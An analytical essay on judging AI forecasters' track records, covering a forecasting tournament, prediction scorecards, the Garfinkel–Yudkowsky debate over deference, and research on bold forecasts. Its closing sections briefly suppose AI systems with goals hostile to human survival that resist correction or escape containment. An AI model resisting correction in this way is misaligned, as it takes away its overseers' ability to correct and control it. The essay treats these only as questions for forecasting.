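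The organizers also found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of existential risk, including the risk from AI. The results on the 38 questions therefore don't favor either people who worry about AI or those who don't. In a related project, 22 people who disagreed about AI looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe that ends humanity or its prospects by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much toward the other during the project.

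The experts' lead on AI can't be credited to the AI safety community, because the tournament did not directly compare that community with its skeptics. The expert group only partly overlapped with the community. Of the experts, 42% had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, but the experts also included specialists in nuclear weapons, climate and disease.

Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in other comparisons. One was an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt on AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters recruited by the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself had the best calibration. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters didn't.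 This confirmation isn't fully independent, because Steinhardt's experiment also used the MATH test and covered some of the same years.

Todd's review of more recent forecasts gives the same ranking, with superforecasters and the public furthest behind and AI experts somewhat closer. He includes his own mistakes, such as his 2025 prediction that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. He thinks AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and says readers would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18.

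### What each design controls for

| Design | Who chose what to grade | Who graded it | Probabilities | Rivals on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The forecasters, and a tracker's creator | The forecasters, and a tracker's creator | No | No |
| Essay | The scorecards' creators and an AI model | The scorecards' creators and AI models | No | No |
| Survey | The organizers | The organizers and their partners | On some questions | Mostly like-minded people |
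| Annual list | The forecasters | The forecasters | No | No |
| Tournament | The organizers | The organizers | Yes | Two expert groups, the public and simple rules |

The tournament controls for the most problems, but it can only score answers to questions that somebody thought of in 2022, and fewer than a quarter of these had been settled after three years. Kokotajlo's description of chatbots becoming agents would have earned him no credit in the tournament unless an organizer had written a question about it. Scenarios and essays show whether a forecaster noticed the right subjects, which is one of the few things the Extropians did well, but they can't show whether the forecaster had the right amount of confidence.

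None of the designs solves the problem of linked predictions.

### The records of prominent skeptics

Most public scorecards grade people who made bold claims for AI. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September 2026. The one hit was an AI gold medal at the Olympiad. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code.

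All five predictions are bullish because the site collects the "loudest" ones. A skeptic who dismissed all five would have been right about four and wrong about the Olympiad forecast, but the ledger doesn't score dismissals. Its 20% success rate is compatible with Todd's more favorable view of company leaders, because the ledger counts a missed deadline as a miss, while Todd allows up to an extra year.

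Comparable scorecards for named skeptics are hard to find. Todd gives only one example of a skeptic's mistake. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that AI has since made, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important ones. Marcus was wrong, but a single quotation chosen by someone who disagrees with him is weak evidence about his overall record, just as the list of Yudkowsky's mistakes is weak evidence about Yudkowsky's.

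Skeptics have also made correct predictions. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. The bets by Caplan and by Barnett and Besiroglu give firmer evidence about people who expected slower progress, because the bettors set the terms in advance.

Mainstream researchers were at least as wrong about mathematics as Marcus. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054, 28 years after OpenAI published its solution. These researchers had no reputation as skeptics, and no scorecard lists them by name, so none of them has suffered much for such a large error.

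The two sides' forecasts also take different amounts of time to settle. Someone who says AI will do something by next year will soon be proved right or wrong, while someone who says it won't happen for 30 years can be proved wrong at any time but can't be proved right until the 30 years have passed. If scorers count only settled forecasts, the second person will have either no record or only failures until then. Scorers can avoid this by asking both people for the probability that it will happen by a fixed date.

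The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from superforecasters and experts on a set of questions that come due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom, the former Extropian, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, and if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one.

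## Whether a past record justifies present trust

A scorer might take every precaution and find that a community was right about AI when most other people were wrong. Matthews reached that verdict with fewer precautions and now trusts the community's members much more. Whether that trust is justified depends on what they were good at, because quite different abilities can lead to a successful prediction.

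A person may be good at noticing important questions before anyone else, at giving well-calibrated probabilities, or at modeling how something works, such as what makes AI improve. A sound model lets them work out what will happen when circumstances change. People often have one of these abilities without the others. A bookmaker can set excellent odds on football matches without ever raising a new question. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a 2022 argument about Yudkowsky, gave the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw the atomic bomb and its danger to humanity years before others did, but also predicted that the Nazis would win the coming war. A listener in the 1930s would have done well to take up Szilard's question about the bomb without adopting his forecast of the war.

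### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, began the argument in June 2022 with his post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had recently published an essay known as "Death with Dignity", which treated humanity's destruction by AI as virtually certain. Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He called Yudkowsky's record "at best fairly mixed" and thought it showed a tendency to express dramatic views with too much confidence.

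Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits of percent, which he called extremely high. But he feared that an exaggerated estimate would draw effort away from other risks, make people anxious and make the community look like a cult. He also noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to defer to him.

Garfinkel considered two of his examples fairly clear failures. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to wipe out humanity by default. As Garfinkel understands it, this fear was a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded, and the institute at first planned to build a superintelligent AI before nanotechnology arrived. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team's AI to surpass human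 abilities between 2005 and 2020, most likely in about 2008 or 2010. The institute announced a new programming language, Flare, to help with the task. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who has followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, recalls that almost no effort went into it.

Both predictions failed, but defenders found mitigating details in each. Oliver Habryka pointed out that the AI passage calls its date "only a guess". Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, noted that Yudkowsky wrote most of the nanotechnology essay at 17, and that Eric Drexler, the leading authority on the subject, then gave a date of about 2015. Bensinger didn't think this excused the error, since relying on someone who is wrong still produces a wrong answer. Drexler's date does suggest that the mistake was partly the community's. Scoring his date and Yudkowsky's as separate failures would count one shared assumption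 twice.

The verdict on AI also depends on which statement a grader picks. In 1999, Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level. Kokotajlo thinks this was a good forecast. He considers 2025–2030 the most likely period, and guesses that Yudkowsky would have given it a 15% chance when even the more thoughtful of his contemporaries would have said 1%. If such an AI arrives by 2030, Yudkowsky would, by these estimates, have given the correct period 15 times the probability they did. But Kokotajlo made both estimates more than two decades later, and Yudkowsky also predicted a nanotechnology war before 2015 in the same sentence as his AI forecast.

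### The disputed examples

Garfinkel's other examples are harder to score. One is the 2008 takeoff debate, where a footnote qualifies the most startling figure, growth by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Hanson raised that idea, and Yudkowsky replied that it "doesn't sound right" except at the very end of the process, once an AI had nanotechnology.

Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky treated early arguments about AI risk as nearly decisive when they still had important gaps. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. The usual arguments at the time assumed a sudden takeoff, which many researchers have come to doubt. A related example is "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to conclude that an advanced AI will act as if it were maximizing some fixed goal. Garfinkel believes later criticism showed that the theorem implies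 little about real AI systems. Rohin Shah, who wrote one of the criticisms Garfinkel relied on, replied that he had objected to only one way of using these arguments, and that Yudkowsky might have had a better one in mind.

Habryka thought Yudkowsky was probably right in all the disputed examples. He put the chance of doom above 50%, so an estimate of 50% looked too low to him. None of these disagreements has an outcome that a grader could check. Readers will think Yudkowsky overconfident if they already find the arguments for AI risk weak, and perceptive if they find them strong, so the disputed examples can't help anyone decide how far to trust his judgment of that risk.

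Garfinkel's last complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken his failures into account. Habryka replied that Yudkowsky had long disowned his early work, and Bensinger cited a series of essays, about 20,000 words long, on Yudkowsky's youthful mistakes. Garfinkel had read these as an explanation of why Yudkowsky took so long to fear AI, with little about why his dates were wrong. Another reader observed that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from a person's record. But we consult the record to guess whether someone will make the same mistake again, and a forecaster who has understood an error is less likely to repeat it.

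### Objections to the list

Habryka objected that the post was titled as a balanced review of how much to defer to Yudkowsky but listed only negative examples. Garfinkel answered that he had chosen a bland title to avoid a quarrel, and that this may have been a mistake. But he pointed out that he had said in the introduction that he would focus on "negative aspects" and had described the examples as cherry-picked in a heading. He had also written that a fuller review would surely give a better impression. In a footnote, he defended the selection by arguing that Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes.

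This defense works for a modest conclusion, since two failures are enough to correct someone who thinks Yudkowsky is never wrong. But Garfinkel's thesis compares Yudkowsky with other people who have thought about AI risk, and he said nothing about their records. Habryka was confident he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism, but nobody in the discussion tested this by writing one. Garfinkel's post therefore lacks a baseline, as does an admirer's list of successful predictions.

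Habryka also compared citing Yudkowsky's early writing to digging up someone's high-school essays. As a teenager, Habryka had believed that the American economy would collapse because the government was building a surveillance state, and that any given nuclear plant was quite likely to explode within a year. Garfinkel thought the comparison failed because Yudkowsky had helped found an organization and spent years of his career on his belief. The old forecast also closely resembled the new one, since both said that an emerging technology would probably kill everyone soon. Bensinger drew the opposite lesson from that work, because he thinks less of a student who holds an alarming belief and does nothing about it than of one who acts.

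Acting on a belief shows sincerity and initiative, but it doesn't make the probability estimate more accurate. The stronger reason for discounting the early work is that the two clear failures came only about two years apart and both assumed that technology was about to accelerate sharply, so they are close to being one mistake. Habryka pointed out that they can't support Garfinkel's later claim that Yudkowsky made such predictions "at each stage" of his career. There is also some evidence that Yudkowsky's outlook changed. According to Bensinger, he expected AI to take longer to master Go than his colleague Carl Shulman did, and in the early 2010s he probably expected advanced AI later than most people who worried about it.

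### "The price of entry"

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made the most important objection. He argued that most people without a mixed record have no record at all, because they never made large claims. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but he thought such people are worth listening to mainly to learn which ideas to take seriously. He considered the effective altruism community's strong shift toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

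Ngo is right that silence shouldn't count as accuracy, since a researcher who made no predictions has an undefined hit rate. But his argument supports a particular kind of trust. In reply, Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker but disputed that his probabilities deserved unusual weight. He argued that the first person to take seriously the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may grow attached to their theories, and some may be early because they were more confident than the evidence justified.

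Garfinkel made a similar point about people who later moved toward Yudkowsky's view. Imagine someone in 2020 gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most people raised their estimates, though to nowhere near 50%. The early warning drew attention to a real danger, but this doesn't show that 50% was ever reasonable.

Even credit for originality should be checked. One reader found a December 1998 message on the Extropians' mailing list in which Yudkowsky argued that it would be good to let a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Nick Bostrom answered that a machine could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally. Yudkowsky had to be persuaded of this point, which is now one of the basic premises of the case for AI risk.

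### When the exact probability matters

Ngo thought few decisions depend on whether an expert's probability is too high by a factor of two. Shah's counterexample was a funder choosing between AI safety and preventing pandemics that could end humanity. Preventing such a pandemic achieves much less if AI is going to kill everyone anyway.

| Chance of doom from AI | Value left in preventing other causes of extinction |
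|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% |

Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky's figure was about 99.99%, while another participant guessed that it was nearer 95% after allowing for the chance that he was mistaken. Raising the figure from 50% to 95% makes the pandemic work ten times less valuable, and raising it from 50% to 99.99% makes the work 5,000 times less valuable. But every row of the table leads to the same conclusion about whether AI deserves any attention at all.

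Ngo replied that people shouldn't take an expert's probabilities one at a time. He would correct Yudkowsky's whole outlook for overconfidence, give it a share of the available money and effort, and let it influence the decisions that matter most under that outlook. Shah found this reasonable but pointed out that somebody still has to set the share, and that raising it from 10% to 20% doubles what Yudkowsky's side receives. Yudkowsky's track record still matters because it is one of the few things that could justify one share over another.

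### Garfinkel's second thoughts

After reading the replies, Garfinkel posted a comment on what he would change. He accepted that readers could fairly call his central thesis "importantly under-supported". He had weighed Yudkowsky's long study of the subject against the failed predictions and judged that the two at least balanced, without showing how he reached that judgment. He would either defend it properly or present the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He would also add caveats to the example about coherence arguments or drop it.

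He then explained where the list came from, and regretted not having included this earlier. Some years before, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions and come away with a worse impression of Yudkowsky's record than he expected. When he decided to write, he used the first examples he remembered. He soon realized that he couldn't show they were typical, and he didn't want to take the time to do a full review, so he labeled them cherry-picked. This account is much more useful than the label alone, because readers can see that he had read widely before forming his impression but chose the examples from memory.

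Garfinkel still held that the record suggests a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that communities should discuss such records openly. He also thought Yudkowsky's influence was irrelevant to his reliability, since Yudkowsky's beliefs would be just as accurate if he had published nothing and a freak magnetic storm had planted the same ideas in readers' brains. One reader objected that, by choosing to publish, Yudkowsky showed he knew which ideas were important. Both can be right, because the reader was crediting Yudkowsky with noticing the question, while Garfinkel was judging the probabilities Yudkowsky gave.

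By the end, the two sides were closer than their tone suggests. Kokotajlo called Yudkowsky the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk from about 2004 to 2014, but also described him as overconfident throughout his career. He advised readers to move their probabilities toward Yudkowsky's without adopting his.

### Why a bold success can be a warning sign

In the discussion, Yudkowsky's early warning about AI counted in his favor, against his failures. Research on economic forecasters suggests that a bold success can be evidence of bad judgment. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) supports this claim with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts published in the *Wall Street Journal*.

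Suppose, for example, that 20 out of 1,000 new products will become big hits. Early excitement surrounds 80% of the future hits, but also 10% of the other products. That makes 16 hits and 98 others, so a product that attracts early excitement has only a 14% chance of becoming a hit. A cautious forecaster knows this and never predicts a hit, while a bold one predicts a hit every time there is early excitement.

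| | Hits correctly called | False alarms | Hits missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious forecaster | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Bold forecaster | 16 | 98 | 4 | 102 |

The bold forecaster has 16 spectacular successes but is wrong five times as often as the other forecaster, who saw the same evidence and did not overreact to it. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are so rare that people who use all the available information seldom predict them.

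In the newspaper data, Denrell and Fang examined quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that this analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. He also describes Sung Won Sohn, who correctly predicted high inflation when most forecasters expected it to be low. Sohn credited his forecast to a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

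A critic writing for the finance site Daily Speculations attacked Denrell and Fang's study for using only three years of data, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction, and as correct if the outcome was also that far from the average. They found a correlation of 0.53 between a forecaster's share of correct extreme forecasts and their average error, which the critic thought would arise naturally from the way the measure works. Forecasters who often stray from the consensus will indeed make more correct extreme forecasts and, as long as the consensus is usually about right, more large errors. But Denrell and Fang proposed this same mechanism, so the criticism hardly weakens their argument.

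The study's short period is a more serious weakness. All the forecasters faced the same few surprises, so the study has far fewer independent tests than forecasts. In a period when extreme outcomes were common, the people furthest from the consensus could have had the best averages as well as the most famous successes. AI since about 2020 may be such a period, which makes it hard to tell which of its bold forecasters had good judgment.

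Denrell claims more than the data support when he says in the interview that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". Suppose another forecaster in the invented example had better information, with excitement surrounding 80% of the hits but only 0.5% of the other products. This forecaster would also call 16 hits, but would raise about five false alarms instead of 98. The two lists of successes would be identical, so the false alarms would be the only evidence of which forecaster was skilled. Denrell does acknowledge that luck matters less in some fields than in others, and gives the example that no outsider wins the Olympic 100 meters by chance.

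A listener might also want things other than accuracy. The bold forecaster raised the chance of finding a hit from 2% to 14%, so an investor who backed every product the forecaster recommended would come out ahead if each hit earned more than about six times what each failure lost. But the investor would be wrong to treat each recommendation as nearly certain. Ngo holds a similar view of Yudkowsky, that listeners should take his ideas seriously but correct for his confidence.

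### From individual forecasters to a community

The newspaper forecasters answered the same questions every quarter, so the record includes their false alarms as well as their successes. To apply the result to a community, a scorer needs a list of its other bold predictions. The Extropians made many, including an early end to aging and molecular factories within a couple of decades, so their early interest in AI looks much like one of the bold forecaster's 16 hits. The people who worried about AI in 2015 are harder to judge, because admirers define the group by the prediction that succeeded and rarely ask what else its members expected.

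Groups have one advantage over individuals. If members overreact in different directions, their errors partly cancel out. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts worked well in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. But the median won't help if members overreact to the same thing, as people who read the same essays may well do.

A good record can predict future accuracy. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found that psychological traits are useful predictors of forecasters' accuracy when little else is known about them, but that past performance becomes the better predictor as more information accumulates. This supports placing more trust in forecasters with good records when they have answered many questions and the new questions are similar. A community known for one large success meets neither condition.

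### From capabilities to catastrophe

People who cite the AI safety community's successful predictions are usually interested in a different kind of forecast, that advanced AI may destroy humanity. For that to happen, AI would have to become extremely capable, its goals would have to conflict with human survival, and people would have to fail to correct or contain it. A record of predicting AI's progress is directly relevant only to the first condition.

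Suppose two readers each thought in 2015 that there was a 25% chance of sufficiently powerful AI by 2040, and both have since raised their estimate to 75% because of events. They still disagree about what such an AI would do.

| | Chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives | Overall risk in 2015 | Overall risk now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| Pessimist | 80% | 20% | 60% |

Both readers should be three times as worried as before. But the pessimist's estimate is still 20 times the optimist's, because the forecasters' success was not evidence about the part on which the readers disagreed.

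The best case for trusting a community now because its past predictions succeeded starts from how people used to dismiss AI risk. Many skeptics said that powerful AI was too far away to worry about, and seldom examined the rest of the argument. Those who rejected that excuse have spent years on the rest of the argument, which is what matters now. The tournament also offers some support, since experts underestimated AI's progress on four benchmarks by less than superforecasters did. The experts also gave higher estimates of existential risk, and *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. A reader who trusts whichever group was less wrong about AI's progress will lean toward the more worried one.

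The case would be stronger still if the capability forecasts and the fear both came from one sound model of AI. Gwern argues that Yudkowsky had such a model. On this view, modern AI confirms his expectation that simple, general designs would take over one field after another, and that people wouldn't know how to give them safe goals. Bensinger, though, agrees that Yudkowsky loses credit on the first point, compared with Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, for failing to predict the success of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. If Yudkowsky was right about AI's importance but wrong about how people would build it, his correct prediction lends less support to conclusions that depend on how AI works.

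The best argument against trusting a community because of its past record begins with the people who were right about AI's progress and aren't afraid of it. Gwern names Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who have long expected machines to surpass people and, by Gwern's account, have no interest in making them safe because they think it will turn out well. Both they and the people who fear AI predicted rapid progress, so the likelihood ratio between the two views is about one to one, and the successful prediction gives no reason to prefer either.

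Among individual forecasters in the tournament, short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to beliefs about existential risk. This is also some evidence against treating past success as a reason to trust present predictions, but it is weaker than it may appear because the accuracy scores covered 38 questions, many unrelated to AI. Someone who forecast AI well and hydrogen prices badly could get a mediocre score.

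People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. They may all doubt that governments handle danger well, which would be a reasonable basis for all three estimates. Or they may be inclined to expect disaster. One reader of Garfinkel's post observed that people with this inclination could find dangers that others overlook, because they would spend more time looking. Such a person could deserve full credit for finding the danger from AI and still overestimate it.

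Forecasts of extinction are also hard to score, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Survival is still evidence against a confident forecast with a near date, but it is only weak evidence against a forecast of a 5% chance over a century. One reader suggested that humanity's survival past 2010 shouldn't count against Yudkowsky's fear of nanotechnology, since nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. Another replied with a story about a friend who is 99% sure that a device in the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding each minute. If ten minutes pass without an explosion, the chance that the friend is right falls to about 9%, even though the listener would not have survived to observe an explosion. The first reader conceded the point.

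Forecasts about the disputed steps between AI capability and catastrophe would be more relevant evidence. People could have predicted, with dates and probabilities, how reliably training would give AI systems the goals their developers intended, and how often the systems would resist correction. A group that did well on many such questions would have earned some trust in its views on the risk itself. The dispute over whether MIRI expected AI to misunderstand human values concerns roughly this kind of prediction, but MIRI gave no probability, and the two sides disagree about what the prediction meant.
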